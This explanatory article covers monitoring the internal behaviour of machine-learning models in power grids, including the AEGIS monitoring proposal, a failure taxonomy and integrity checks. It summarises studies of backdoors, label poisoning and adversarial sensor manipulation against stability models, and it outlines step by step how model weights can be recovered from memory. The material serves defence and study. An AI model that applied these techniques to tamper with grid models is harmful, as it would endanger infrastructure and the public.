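# Monitoring the internal behaviour of AI models that run in power grids and other energy infrastructure

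## AI models in grid operation and how they fail silently

Electricity companies use machine-learning models to forecast demand, to spot failing equipment and, so far mostly in research, to predict whether the grid is about to become unstable. Monitoring the internal behaviour of such a model means recording the numbers its layers produce and the sequence of operations its software carries out as it runs. Engineers then compare that record with one from runs they judged normal. Monitoring only the inputs and outputs can miss failures, because a model that has gone wrong, through tampering or by accident, can still produce answers in the right format and of a plausible size.

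### Predicting whether the grid will hold

Transient stability assessment means judging whether a grid's synchronous generators will stay synchronised after a large disturbance, such as a short circuit on a major line. Conventional power stations feed the grid through these generators, whose heavy rotors normally turn in step across the network. Within a fraction of a second of a short circuit, some rotors speed up and others slow down, and for a few seconds they swing against one another. They usually settle back into step. If one drifts too far from the rest, protective equipment disconnects its generator, the remaining generators have to make up the lost power, and the disturbance may spread.

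The traditional way to find out is to simulate it. For each generator the textbook model is the swing equation,

M · d²δ/dt² = Pm − Pe,

where δ is the angle of the rotor relative to a reference that turns at the grid's normal speed, M measures the rotor's inertia, Pm is the mechanical power that the turbine puts in and Pe is the electrical power that the generator sends out. When a fault blocks the way out for electrical power, Pe drops, the right-hand side turns positive and the rotor accelerates. The difficulty is that Pe depends on the angles of all the other generators and on which lines are in service. A computer therefore has to solve the equations of the whole grid together, in steps of a few milliseconds, over several seconds of simulated time, and then start again for the next disturbance on the list. By the time it reaches the end of the list the wind may have dropped or a line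 may have tripped, and the results describe a grid that no longer exists.

Sadric, Pütz and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Machine Learning*, survey nearly 800 papers on methods that take the layout of the grid as an input. They attribute the interest in machine learning to the fact that physics-based methods are accurate but can be too slow for operation. With machine learning, engineers do the slow work in advance. They simulate many disturbances, label each case stable or unstable, and train a neural network to reproduce the labels from measurements. Each inference, meaning one run of the trained model on one input, then takes little computation. The model approximates the simulations, and it is only as good as their coverage of the conditions that the grid later meets.

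Analysis of sensor data is the broader and more established use. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* reports that grid operators in the United States and elsewhere have begun to use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults. Some of these systems use image recognition. POWER Magazine's *Empowering the Grid* describes utilities that are testing camera networks and using a model to check the images for damage, such as a cracked pole or a bent switch arm, before the damage interrupts service.

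### Advice more than control

It is hard to establish how much AI runs in live grid operation, even for regulators. In September 2026, the New York Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses, noting that the extent of those uses "remains unclear" (Utility Dive, 2026). The uses it could name are outside the control room. Utilities in the state use AI to model outages and electricity usage, National Grid uses it to help free up connection capacity for large customers, and the New York Power Authority uses it to analyse drone data for vegetation management. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI to look for potential equipment problems before they affect customers.

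Closer to real-time operation, AI is usually described as decision support. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, presents machine learning as a source of real-time insights and recommendations that human operators then act on. ISON's *Knowledge Sharing Brief AI in Power Systems* (2024), from an international network of system operators, took the same view and described much of the work as research scoping. Adoption has advanced since then, though perhaps less than enthusiasm has. POWER Magazine cites an October 2025 survey of more than 160 executives in utilities, oil and gas, and renewables, in which 96% said AI was a strategic focus for their company and 42% were still exploring it or at an early stage of implementation.

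AI shows signs of moving towards the control room. The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission funds AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*). Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned utility, told journalists in September 2026 that it would have AI agents carry out multi-step processes autonomously, but declined to say which ones. It said human operators would remain accountable. However, Sadric and colleagues still list limited real-world deployment among their field's open problems, and *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) reports that uneven outputs and outputs that nobody can audit hold back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why.

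On this evidence, forecasting and inspection models are in everyday use, while neural networks that assess transient stability are, in most places, either still being researched or used only to advise operators. Models that only advise can still do harm. A working group on machine learning in grid operation, set up by CIGRE, the international association of power-system engineers, warns in its summary that less human oversight can leave people with a poorer understanding of how AI-driven outcomes affect the grid. Operators also have little time to check a model's output. The model is used because it is faster than the simulation it replaced, so an operator who has a minute to act cannot rerun that simulation as the obvious check.

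### A small example network

Suppose that a transmission operator runs the following model. The operator, the model and its readings are invented, and the example is deliberately small.

The example grid has 20 phasor measurement units, which are sensors that each measure the voltage and current at one point as a magnitude and an angle. Each unit stamps its readings with satellite time so that engineers can compare angles from distant places. Real units commonly report dozens of times a second, but the model in this example takes one set of readings per second from all 20 units. It therefore makes 86,400 inferences a day, and each time it answers "stable" or "unstable". "Stable" means that the generators would stay synchronised if one of the large disturbances on the operator's planning list happened now.

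Write x for the list of readings. The model computes

h₁ = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

h₂ = ReLU(W₂h₁ + b₂)

s = w·h₂ + b

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

and outputs "unstable" if p is above one half. The numbers in W₁, W₂ and w are the weights. Training sets them, along with the offsets b₁, b₂ and b, and in this model they stay fixed afterwards. Each of the first two lines is a layer: it multiplies its input by weights, adds an offset and applies ReLU, the rectified linear unit, which keeps a positive number as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. A weighted sum of 2.3 stays 2.3, and a weighted sum of −0.7 becomes 0. The resulting lists h₁ and h₂ are the layer activations. They change with every inference, and the operator normally never sees them, since the screen shows only the final answer. The graph networks that Sadric and colleagues review have the same ingredients, plus a step in which every point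 of the grid collects values from its neighbours.

The computation graph is the map of the model's operations, with an arrow from each operation to the ones that use its result. The execution path is the sequence of operations and code branches that the software runs for one inference. For the example network, this path hardly varies. The software fetches the readings, computes the two layers, computes the score and returns the answer. If the reading from one unit fails to arrive, the program takes a different branch and fills the gap with the last known value. The path varies more in other models because their code can skip the remaining layers once an intermediate result looks good enough.

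### Why a confident answer proves little

The last line of the example model turns any score s into a number p between 0 and 1. If s is −4, p is about 0.018, and the screen might read "stable, 98%". The formula gives the same 98% even if a sensor's clock has drifted or someone has altered the weights, as long as s comes out at −4. A well-formed output therefore shows little more than that the calculation finished.

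Confidence can even rise as the input becomes stranger. In a network of ReLU layers, the score s is a linear function of the readings within any region where the same neurons stay at zero. The number of such regions is finite, so if the readings move ever further from the training data in one direction, they eventually enter a last region and never leave it. From there s changes linearly, and unless the slope is exactly zero, its magnitude grows without limit, which drives p towards 0 or 1. The model then gives a near-certain output for a grid unlike any in its training data. Real sensor readings have physical limits, so this is the extreme case, but it shows that nothing in the network's construction makes its confidence fall on unfamiliar inputs. RAND warns that an AI system could make erratic decisions in a natural disaster or another emergency that its training data represent poorly.

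Later events do not reliably expose the error either. The example network predicts what would happen if a large disturbance struck, and on most days none does, so it could be wrong every second for a month without causing an outage. Errors in a demand forecast, by contrast, show up within hours, when meters record how much power customers used. Tami Wilson, Santee Cooper's chief financial officer, told Utility Dive that an error of one degree in the weather forecast can shift the utility's load by about 100 megawatts, and that a shortfall on an extreme day could cost up to $100,000 an hour in emergency power.

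Silent misbehaviour is a wrong or manipulated output that looks valid and comes with no error message. Corrupted weights, altered code, a drifting sensor or unfamiliar weather can each cause it. Monitoring the model's internals could help detect it, because a wrong output may involve activations or code branches that do not occur in normal inferences. However, a wrong output may also come from internal activity that looks normal, and how often this happens is an empirical question.

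Some problems arise from interactions between grid operators, so a monitor inside any single model might not detect them. RAND researchers ran thousands of simulations of a power grid, increasing the number of operators who had AI. Beyond a critical mass, the whole grid performed worse because operators without AI struggled to respond to the unexpected actions of those who had it.

### AEGIS, a proposal to monitor from the inside

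In *Enabling Live Behavioral Monitoring of Mission-Critical AI Systems*, David Oygenblik, a doctoral student at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposes AEGIS (AI Examination and Guarding through Implementation Scrutinization), a system for monitoring this kind of model. His example is an AI system at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, a US Department of Energy research laboratory, that analyses live sensor data to predict grid instability. In his scenario, an attacker has altered the model's code or training data to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker chose. When the grid enters a particular state, the backdoor activates and the system recommends control actions that worsen the instability, causing cascading failures. Oygenblik argues that a scientist who watched only the physical grid would notice too late. This is plausible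 because generators can lose synchronism within seconds, but the scenario is hypothetical and he cites no such attack on a working grid.

The proposal treats the laboratory's models as black boxes, so AEGIS first recovers them. It takes a snapshot of the memory of the computer running a model and rebuilds the model's weights, computation graph and code from it. This extends a system described in *ZEN Accepted to NDSS 26* (Oygenblik, 2025). The six models in the preliminary results were image and language models, and none came from a grid.

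AEGIS derives boundary constraints from the recovered copy. It runs harmless test data through the copy and draws up a control and data flow graph, a map of which code runs in which order and which values pass between the steps. This graph serves as a signature of normal inference. AEGIS then forces particular execution paths to run, or drives particular weights to high activation, and places constraints on the parts of the model where these interventions reduce accuracy. This is efficient because the monitor can concentrate on the components that can do damage. Oygenblik acknowledges that complicated but innocent custom code can resemble a backdoor, so the profiling may produce false positives or miss real backdoors. He hopes to reduce such errors by combining records of the running code with features of the code at rest.

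In the last stage, live monitoring, AEGIS inserts checks into the inference code at each layer. These test for activations beyond their boundaries and for unexpected changes in the execution path, such as an early stop. A language model summarises the anomalies for a human operator. On the example network, AEGIS would check h₁, h₂ and the sequence of code branches 86,400 times a day.

The plan for when to start logging looks unfinished. Because extra checks slow a model down, Oygenblik would start logging only after an anomalous event, and he gives a misclassification as an example. That works in a test, where somebody has the right answers, but in live operation nobody can see a silent misclassification. Some other event would have to start the logging, presumably a breached boundary.

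The proposal has support from the Department of Energy, which chose Oygenblik for a programme that pays doctoral students to do part of their thesis research at a national laboratory. He announced the award on 12 May 2026 in *Selected for the DOE Office of Science Graduate Student Research (SCGSR) Award*. The department had announced 75 such awards the day before, based on scientific review by external experts (Department of Energy, 2026). It renamed his host laboratory, NREL, the National Laboratory of the Rockies on 1 December 2025, after he wrote the proposal (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Renames NREL “National Lab of the Rockies”*, 2025).

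The twelve-month plan schedules model recovery for June and July 2026, the security evaluation that yields the constraints for August to October, and live monitoring in the laboratory's simulated environments for November 2026 to January 2027. Trials on the laboratory's real systems and reports to its engineers follow from February to May 2027. The proposal contains no monitoring results, and as of October 2026 no paper with results from AEGIS appears to be public.

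## Choosing which failures the monitor must catch

A monitor such as AEGIS adds work to every inference, so engineers have good reason to decide first which failures it should catch. Some failures take less work to detect. For example, engineers can detect a change in the stored weights by checking them against a saved fingerprint, without recording activations. An internal monitor is worth building for the failures that such checks miss.

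How long a fault lasts also matters. A persistent fault, such as corrupted weights, affects every inference until someone fixes it, for example by reloading the model. A transient fault, such as one manipulated input, affects a single inference. *TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026) draws this distinction for its hardware monitor for embedded devices, because a fault's duration determines how much evidence the monitor receives. In the example network, the monitor has 60 chances a minute to catch a persistent fault, but only one chance to catch a transient fault.

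*Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) sorts attacks by whether they target the model, private information, or the underlying hardware and software. An attacker who copies the model or works out which data trained it leaves its answers correct, so these attacks call for access control rather than a behavioural monitor.

### Corrupted weights

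A computer stores each weight as a row of bits. A memory fault or an attacker can flip a bit, and the effect depends mostly on which bit it is. In the common 32-bit format, flipping the last bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it to 0.50000006, while flipping the top bit of the exponent changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸. In the example network, a weight that large would push one of the numbers in h₁ to an enormous value or to zero. The score s could then stay far on one side, and the screen would show the same answer every second with complete confidence. If that answer were "stable", it would match what a healthy model shows on most days.

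Sateesan and Dushku measured the effect of random bit flips on an image classifier with about 0.6 million weights and an accuracy of 84.0%. They ran three separate sequences of flips and tested the model at six points in each, from 1 flip to 500. Of the 18 corrupted models, 8 stayed within 0.1 percentage points of the original accuracy. The other 10 lost between 49.6 and 73.7 points, which left the worst of them about as accurate as random guessing among ten classes. The number of flips did not reliably predict the damage, since ten flips lowered accuracy by 72.7 points in one sequence while 200 flips in another did not lower it. Because the 18 models come from only three sequences, they are weak evidence of how often a random flip does harm.

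The number format made a large difference. Models with weights stored as 8-bit or 4-bit integers barely lost accuracy even after 500 random flips. With 8-bit floating-point weights, five of the 18 models failed, and in all five a flip had produced "not a number", a special value that computers use for undefined results. The example network answers "unstable" if p is above one half. In standard computer arithmetic, any such comparison with "not a number" is false, so if the value reached the last line of the calculation, the network would answer "stable" by default. A one-line test for invalid numbers would prevent this.

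Corruption in stored weights persists across inferences, but a fault in the arithmetic may last for only one. Sateesan and Dushku did not include such arithmetic faults in their tests.

### Drifting sensors and unfamiliar conditions

Sensor drift corrupts the model's inputs but leaves its weights intact. On a 60 Hz grid, a clock error of 100 microseconds in a phasor measurement unit shifts every angle from that unit by about 2 degrees. The model's activations shift too, but if the clock drifts slowly, they look much the same from one second to the next. The fault persists while the model's answers look ordinary to the operator, and the first answers to go wrong are those for grid states close to the boundary between stable and unstable.

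Tests with random noise give a rough idea of how sensitive these models can be to drift. Li, Zhang and Li (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Resilience in Power Systems*, tested a model of short-term voltage stability (whether voltages recover in the seconds after a disturbance) on a standard simulated grid with 39 buses, the points where lines, generators and loads connect. Accuracy fell from 99.32% on clean data to 98.41% with noise of roughly 0.3% of the signal's size, 92.49% at 1% and 85.28% at about 3%. These figures may not hold for drift, because noise partly averages out across sensors and over time, whereas drift continues in one direction.

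Unfamiliar grid conditions are harder to recognise because nothing is broken. The readings are correct and the weights are unchanged since training, but the input is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. For example, a heatwave during maintenance on two major lines might activate neurons in combinations that never occurred in training. The problem lasts as long as the conditions do, which may be hours or weeks. The operator may see a very confident answer, for the reasons given earlier, even though stability models tend to lose accuracy when operating conditions vary. *Intelligent Domain Adaptation for Power System Transient Stability Assessment* (2026) proposes a way to recover part of the lost accuracy.

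### Manipulated inputs

An attacker who can alter sensor readings may make small changes that reverse the model's answer. The weights don't change, and the activations are wrong only for that inference, so the fault is transient unless the attacker keeps altering the readings every second. The operator sees readings and an answer that both look normal.

This works alarmingly well in simulation. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *QSTAformer*, attacked a voltage stability model on the same 39-bus grid by altering its voltage readings by 1% to 5% of the nominal value. The model, a neural network that includes a simulated quantum circuit, had scored above 99% on clean data. Under one kind of attack, in which the attacker had only partial knowledge of the model, accuracy fell to about 20%, well below the 50% or so expected from guessing between the model's two possible answers. Under two other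 kinds of attack, accuracy collapsed entirely. Training on examples of the attacks brought it back to about 95%, though only against attacks of the same kinds.

It is less clear whether these changes would go unnoticed in practice. Li and colleagues argue that they fall within the normal error of phasor measurement units, but that seems doubtful for the larger changes, since the relevant standard generally limits steady-state error to 1%. The model also takes active and reactive power as inputs, so a check that compared these with the altered voltage magnitudes might have caught some of the attacks.

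The study that tested noise also combined altered readings with missing ones, as if the attacker had blocked part of the sensor network too. Its five models, all trained on such attacks, scored between 82.82% and 96.66%. The two simplest, a decision tree and a support vector machine, stayed below 88%. Training on such attacks therefore helps, but it still leaves many errors for another safeguard to catch.

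Attackers on a grid also face a constraint that they do not face with photographs. Zhang and colleagues point out that false readings have to obey the laws of physics and get past the detection software that operators already run. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) concludes that an attack cannot be both highly effective and well hidden, but its argument concerns models that detect false data and may not carry over to models that assess stability.

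### Poisoned labels

If someone alters the "stable" and "unstable" labels in the training data, training produces wrong weights, and the model has a persistent fault from its first day of service.

In *A Multi-module Robust Method for Transient Stability Assessment*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024) measured how much false training labels worsen stability assessment on a simplified Chinese regional grid with 15 generators and 85 buses. They trained three ordinary neural networks with 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels made false. A model trained on clean labels scored 99.21%. The ordinary networks scored between 91.7% and 93.4% with 10% false labels, and between 84.5% and 88.8% with 30%.

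The network scored lowest, with about 15.5% of test cases wrong, in a test where the only false labels were unstable cases marked as stable. The accuracy figures do not separate the two types of error, but the data were balanced between stable and unstable cases. If all the errors were missed instabilities, the network missed about 31% of the unstable cases. An operator would see a working model that classified cases as stable somewhat too often.

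An internal monitor is poorly suited to catching the effects of poisoned training data. If engineers record the monitor's baseline of normal inferences from a model trained on such data, the baseline will include the wrong behaviour as normal. It is better to correct false labels before deployment. Wang and colleagues grouped similar cases without looking at their labels, then used the groups to correct between 93% and 99% of the false labels. When experts also relabelled a small share of the cases, accuracy with 30% false labels rose to between 98.0% and 98.7%. If the labels came from simulations, the operator can also rerun a sample of them and compare the results with the labels.

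### Backdoors

A backdoor in the weights also usually originates in training. The altered weights are always present, but the model gives wrong answers only while the attacker's chosen condition holds, so a monitor may get anywhere from one chance to thousands to see those answers.

Ordinary accuracy tests are unlikely to reveal such a backdoor. *Physics-Constrained Backdoor Attacks on Power System Fault Localization* (Bai, Wang and Li, 2022) studied models that identify which line has a fault on a simulated 68-bus grid. When 10% of the training data was poisoned, the models named the attacker's chosen line for more than 98.4% of inputs carrying the attacker's signal, on average. On ordinary inputs, the fully connected network, the same general type as the example network, lost only 0.04 points of accuracy. A convolutional network lost 1.81 points, and a support vector machine, an older method,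 lost 9.31.

*Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jean and Kuniyilh, 2026) reports a similar result on a simulated local distribution network with 123 buses. When the signal was present, the backdoored model classified real voltage faults as normal operation. Its accuracy on clean data was 84%, against 87% for a model without the backdoor. An operator who had never seen the second model would have no reason to find 84% suspicious.

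An attacker can also plant a backdoor in the model's structure or in the program that runs it, without changing any weights. The program might then return "stable" whenever a chosen condition holds, regardless of the weights. As with a backdoor in the weights, the operator sees correct answers until the condition appears. This kind of backdoor may change which operations run, so it is the main reason to record execution paths as well as activations.

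These experiments all ran on simulated grids. They show that models of this kind can be misled, sometimes almost completely, but not how often anyone would succeed against a working control centre.

### What simpler checks can find

The most basic check uses a signed model file. The developer computes a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file does, and signs it with a private key. The operator's software verifies the signature before loading the model. This detects any change made between signing and loading, but not a backdoor that was already there when the developer signed or a bit that flips in memory after loading.

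Hashing the weights repeatedly while the model runs closes the second gap. The check has to read the copy in memory that the model uses, because that copy can be corrupted while the file on disk is intact. Sateesan and Dushku describe two published schemes for small devices. RADAR compares checksums of groups of weights with stored values and sets any group that doesn't match to zero, while HASHTAG hashes the weights in the most vulnerable layers. For a stability model, reloading the signed copy is safer than setting weights to zero, which seems unwise because nobody has tested the network without those weights.

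For faulty readings, grid operators already have a tool called state estimation. The software looks for the set of voltages and angles across the grid, u, that best explains all the readings at once. It does so by minimising

J = Σ (xᵢ − gᵢ(u))² / σᵢ²,

where xᵢ is the reading from sensor i, gᵢ(u) is what that sensor should read if the grid is in state u, and σᵢ is the sensor's normal error. The differences xᵢ − gᵢ(u) are the residuals. If the sensors are healthy, J is on average about equal to the number of readings minus the number of unknowns.

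The 20 units in the example supply 80 numbers, four from each unit. If the operator uses them to estimate the voltage magnitude and angle at 25 points, there are 50 unknowns, and J would average about 30 and exceed 60 less than one time in a thousand. A reading that was off by ten times its normal error could add as much as 100 to J, so the drifting clock would stand out. This requires overlapping sensors, because if no other reading constrains the same part of the grid, the software adjusts u to fit the false reading.

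The check also misses false readings that describe another physically possible state of the grid, because they fit as well as true ones and J stays low. Bai and colleagues designed their backdoor signal to satisfy the power-flow equations, equipment limits and the conditions for passing a bad-data check. They don't report testing it separately against a working detector, but the design suggests that residuals alone would be a weak defence against a capable attacker.

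Physical checks can catch a demand forecast that is negative or exceeds what the connected customers could draw, but the example network gives a one-word answer, which leaves almost nothing to check directly. The operator can instead rerun a sample of cases through the full simulation afterwards. If each run takes ten minutes, one computer can check 144 of the day's 86,400 answers, or one in 600. A day of random checks would have about a 76% chance of catching a persistent fault that corrupted 1% of answers, but would almost certainly miss a single manipulated answer. Random sampling also works badly if the model fails only in rare grid states, so the operator should favour unusual cases.

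### Integrity or behaviour

To check for corrupted weights, an operator could use integrity checks such as hashes and signatures, which show whether the weights have changed, or behavioural monitoring, which shows whether the model acts differently.

The argument against integrity checks is that they flag harmless changes too. In the image-model experiment, a hash would have flagged all 18 corrupted models, although 8 of them worked as well as before. The behavioural monitor flagged those 8 about as rarely as it flagged the intact model. Sateesan and Dushku argue that this selectivity is valuable where recovery is difficult, as on a satellite or a remote sensor, and that integrity checks suit places where recovery is easy. They regard the two methods as complementary.

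In a control centre, reloading a small model from a signed copy takes seconds, and even a harmless flip is worth knowing about because it may point to failing memory or an intruder. In the experiment, "harmless" meant that average accuracy on 8,000 test images hardly moved. But a weight that matters only during a rare grid emergency could change without affecting such an average, and the behavioural monitor could not detect the change before the emergency. The argument for tolerating harmless changes is stronger for a device in a remote substation, which may be slow to reload and hard to reach.

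A more serious limitation of integrity checks is that they cannot detect failures that leave the files unchanged. A hash will still match when a sensor drifts, an attacker feeds in false readings, or a backdoor that was present when the files were signed becomes active. For most grid models, it is therefore sensible to hash the weights and code and design the behavioural monitor to catch the remaining failures.

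### Matching failures to checks

The table applies this to the example network. It assumes that the signature covers the code as well as the weights, and that the operator reruns a daily sample of simulations.

| Failure | Signed file | Repeated weight hash | Measurement residuals | Sampled simulations | Internal monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights corrupted in memory | No | Yes | No | Probably, if many answers are wrong | If behaviour changes |
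| Sensor drift | No | No | Yes, if sensors overlap | Only if they use independent data | Possibly, as drift grows |
| Unfamiliar grid conditions | No | No | No, the readings are true | Yes, but late | Possibly |
| Manipulated input | No | No | If the readings conflict | Rarely | Possibly |
| Poisoned labels | No | No | No | Yes, over time | Unlikely, the baseline contains the fault |
| Backdoor in weights | If planted after signing | If planted after the reference hash | If the trigger conflicts with other readings | Rarely | Possibly, while active |
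| Backdoor in structure or code | If planted after signing | No | If the trigger conflicts with other readings | Rarely | Possibly, through the execution path |

The operator of the example network could hash the weights in memory once a minute, so that a harmful bit flip would affect at most about 60 answers before the check found it. Residuals would catch most sensor drift, and a review of the training labels would catch poisoning before deployment. The internal monitor would then have to catch unfamiliar conditions, manipulated readings that agree with one another, and backdoors when they activate.

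Unfamiliar and manipulated inputs are also difficult to detect. Sateesan and Dushku's monitor missed most unfamiliar and manipulated images, so the operator should not assume that activations will reveal such inputs on a grid model. Unfamiliar conditions are probably the best place to start, because they arise without an attacker and usually last long enough for the monitor to examine thousands of inferences.

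## Getting access to the inside of a deployed model

An internal monitor has to read the model's activations, but deployed software normally discards them once the next layer has used them. How hard they are to obtain depends mostly on who controls the code. If the operator built the model, an engineer can expose them with a few lines of code. If a vendor delivered a sealed program, the operator must either get the vendor's help or recover the model from the computer's memory, which is slow and may still require the vendor's permission.

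### When the code is available

The easiest method is a hook, a function that the software framework runs whenever a layer finishes. In PyTorch, a widely used framework for neural networks, the hook receives the layer, its input and its output (*torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*). In the example network, a hook after each ReLU step would copy h₁ and h₂ to the monitor every second. The hook can also change the layer's output, so a faulty or malicious one could turn "unstable" into "stable". The operator should therefore review and sign the hook's code along with the model.

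Hooks can stop working without an error message. *PyTorch hooks Part 2* explains that they run only if the program uses the framework's standard call method, so code that bypasses that method also skips the hooks. Hooks can also fail after compilation, which translates the model into faster code. By default, PyTorch does not check whether hooks have changed since compilation, so a monitor added later may record nothing. Hooks on some kinds of layer also force those layers to run outside the compiled code, which according to PyTorch can slow the model significantly. Counting the monitor's records can help detect missing data. If fewer than 86,400 arrive in a day, something has gone wrong, even if every record looks normal.

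Vendors often deliver a model as a compiled file with fixed inputs and outputs. Before compiling it, they can declare h₁ and h₂ as extra outputs, and the operator's program then receives them with every answer. The operator needs neither hooks nor source code, but the vendor has to repeat the work for each new version. Compilers make a model faster by merging neighbouring operations. An extra output may prevent a merge, so the modified file needs its own tests of speed and accuracy.

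The inference runtime, the program that executes the compiled file, may offer tracing instead. NVIDIA's *Engine Tools and Debugging* describes a feature of TensorRT, a runtime for NVIDIA's chips, that lets developers inspect intermediate values as the network runs. The vendor marks the values when building the model, and the runtime then passes each one to a function the developer has written. According to NVIDIA's *Debug Listener*, the data is guaranteed to be valid only until that function finishes, so the function has to copy the numbers immediately.

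These methods show which layers ran and in what order, but they miss branches in the surrounding program, such as the one that fills in a missing sensor reading. To record those, a developer has to add a log line to each branch or run the program under a tracer that records every function call, which slows the program further.

On embedded devices, where TERMon runs, engineers can also tap the hardware, for example by counting executed instructions or observing traffic between the processor and memory. Hardware taps are harder for malicious software to tamper with, but working out which signals belong to which layer usually takes design information from the vendor. An operator who has bought a standard server probably can't add a hardware tap later.

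### Recovering a closed model from memory

A vendor may refuse to help or no longer exist. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) showed that an investigator can still recover a neural network from the memory of the computer that runs it. Encrypting the model file does not prevent this, because the program normally has to decrypt the weights to use them.

The investigator first saves a memory image, which is a copy of everything in the computer's main memory, and then an image of the memory on its graphics processor (GPU), where the weights usually are. GPU memory contains long runs of numbers without labels. Suppose the first layer of the example network has 64 neurons, each of which takes in all 80 readings. W₁ would then be 5,120 consecutive numbers, with nothing to show where they begin or which layer they belong to. The AI Psychiatry software works this out from main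 memory:

1. It finds the Python program that runs the model and searches the list of objects that Python keeps for memory management until it finds one with the structure of a neural network.
2. It follows the links from this object to each layer and notes the name, shape and location of the layer's weights.
3. If the links do not lead all the way to the weights, it searches memory for blocks of data that match these notes. It discards blocks with broken links and blocks that the program has already released. For the first layer of one traffic-sign model, this left one candidate out of three.
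4. It reads the weights from the address given in the remaining block, in GPU memory if necessary, and uses the shape to tell where they end.
5. It builds an empty model with the same layers in a new program, copies the weights into it and runs it.

Oygenblik and colleagues tested this on five image and text models, each built in three versions of the PyTorch framework and three of the TensorFlow framework. They recovered all 30 models completely, and each was exactly as accurate as the original. The largest had 94.6 million weights. Recovery took between 74 seconds and 11 minutes with PyTorch, and between 17 minutes and 5.9 hours with TensorFlow.

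A test on 24 traffic-sign models, each with a backdoor, compared detection with and without access to the weights. A method that could only send inputs to the model and read its answers missed all 24 backdoors, despite running for 41 to 58 hours per model. A method that used the recovered weights found all 24, taking about an hour and a half per model, but also raised four false alarms. The test compared only one method of each kind, so other methods that rely on answers alone might do better.

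AI Psychiatry's main drawback for monitoring is that it produces a copy of the model but no live feed from the original. Capturing the GPU's memory stops the running program, so an operator would have to do it during maintenance or on a spare machine. The operator could then run the copy on another computer, send it the same sensor readings and record its activations. If a bit later flipped in the original, the copy's activations would stay normal, so the operator would also have to compare the two models' answers. Memory images can also serve as evidence after an incident.

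### What ZEN adds

AI Psychiatry recovers weights and standard types of layer, but not the code that runs them. If the vendor invented its own type of layer, the investigator gets the layer's weights but not the calculation that uses them. *Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor, ZEN, that also recovers the code.

ZEN collects the compiled Python functions from main memory and keeps only those that the model's layers use. In an example with a drone, this reduced 59,054 functions to 342. ZEN then compares the layers and code with a library of known public models, picks the closest match and patches in the differences. For the drone, it picked YOLOv5, a public model for detecting objects in images, then changed three functions and added eight. Engineers can add hooks and log lines to the rebuilt model to see its execution paths.

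In tests on 21 models, ZEN picked the right public model every time, and the rebuilt models performed identically or almost identically to the originals. The 14 models that developers had customised are the more informative test, because the other seven were the library's own. Without the recovered code, 13 of the 14 customised models could not run in ONNX, a standard format for exchanging models.

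It is unclear how well ZEN would work on a grid model, because every customised model in the tests had a relative in the library and a vendor's stability model may have none. Oygenblik acknowledges this problem in his proposal for AEGIS and would trace the origins of such models by hand. ZEN also currently works only on neural networks that run in Python, so it would need more engineering for a product written in C++. Both tools need a complete, readable memory image, which some hardware prevents by encrypting memory. Neither helps if the model runs on the vendor's servers, where the operator cannot copy the memory.

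### Permission and the purchase contract

Owning the computer does not necessarily give an operator the right to recover the model on it. Recovery involves copying the vendor's weights and code and reconstructing how they work, which software licences often prohibit as reverse engineering. The vendor may also claim the weights as a trade secret. In the United States, copyright law also restricts breaking technical protections such as encryption, with an exemption for some good-faith security research. EU law lets a lawful user study how a program behaves while running it, but permits decompilation only in narrow cases. How these rules apply to weights in memory is a question for a lawyer, and the safest course is to get the vendor's written permission. Oygenblik and colleagues tested ZEN only on openly published models, so their work offers no precedent for recovering a vendor's proprietary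 model.

The operator's security staff would also have to agree. A full memory image can contain passwords, encryption keys and data from other programs, so taking it out of the control centre creates a new risk.

The operator probably has to ask the vendor anyway, so asking for the monitoring outputs is simpler, preferably before signing the purchase contract. For the example network, the contract could require the vendor to supply h₁, h₂, a list of the code branches that ran and a hash of the loaded weights with every answer. It should also require notice of any update that changes what these values mean. This is little work for a vendor with the source code, whereas the operator would have to repeat the recovery after every update.

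Vendors may reasonably object that activations would help a competitor copy the model, because they reveal far more than a one-word answer. A confidentiality clause would help, as would supplying summary values instead of full activations. It is harder to confirm that the supplied values are accurate, because they come from the software that the operator wants to check, and a program with a backdoor could send normal-looking values. The contract should therefore let an independent expert verify that the values match the model's real activations. AI Psychiatry and ZEN may be more useful for an occasional audit of this kind than for routine monitoring.

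### How much to record

If the second layer of the example network has 32 neurons, each inference produces 64 + 32 = 96 activations, which take up 384 bytes at four bytes each. At 86,400 inferences a day, that comes to about 33 MB daily, or 12 GB a year. The alternative is to store a few summary values per layer, such as the mean, the spread, the largest value and the share of neurons at zero.

The table compares the two options, leaving out timestamps. Its last row is for MobileNetV1, one of the image models in the AI Psychiatry tests. In the standard version of the model, the first layer alone turns a 224 × 224 image into 401,408 numbers.

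| Model | All activations, per day | Four summary values per layer, per day |
|---|---|---|
| Example network, 1 inference per second | 33 MB | 2.8 MB |
| Example network, 60 inferences per second | 2.0 GB | 166 MB |
| First layer of MobileNetV1, 1 inference per second | 139 GB | 1.4 MB |

For the example network, the operator should store every activation, because summaries lose information. For example, if one neuron's activation rises by 1 and another's falls by 1, the mean stays the same. For a large image model, the operator has little choice but to store summaries, at least for the long term.

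Recording also delays the answer. The delay depends on the model and the hardware, so the operator has to measure it, especially for the slowest inferences, because a late answer may be useless. Comparing 96 numbers with stored limits takes far less than a second, so the example system can finish the check before it displays the answer. If a model has a tighter deadline, the program can release the answer before checking the activations, but any flag will then arrive after the answer.

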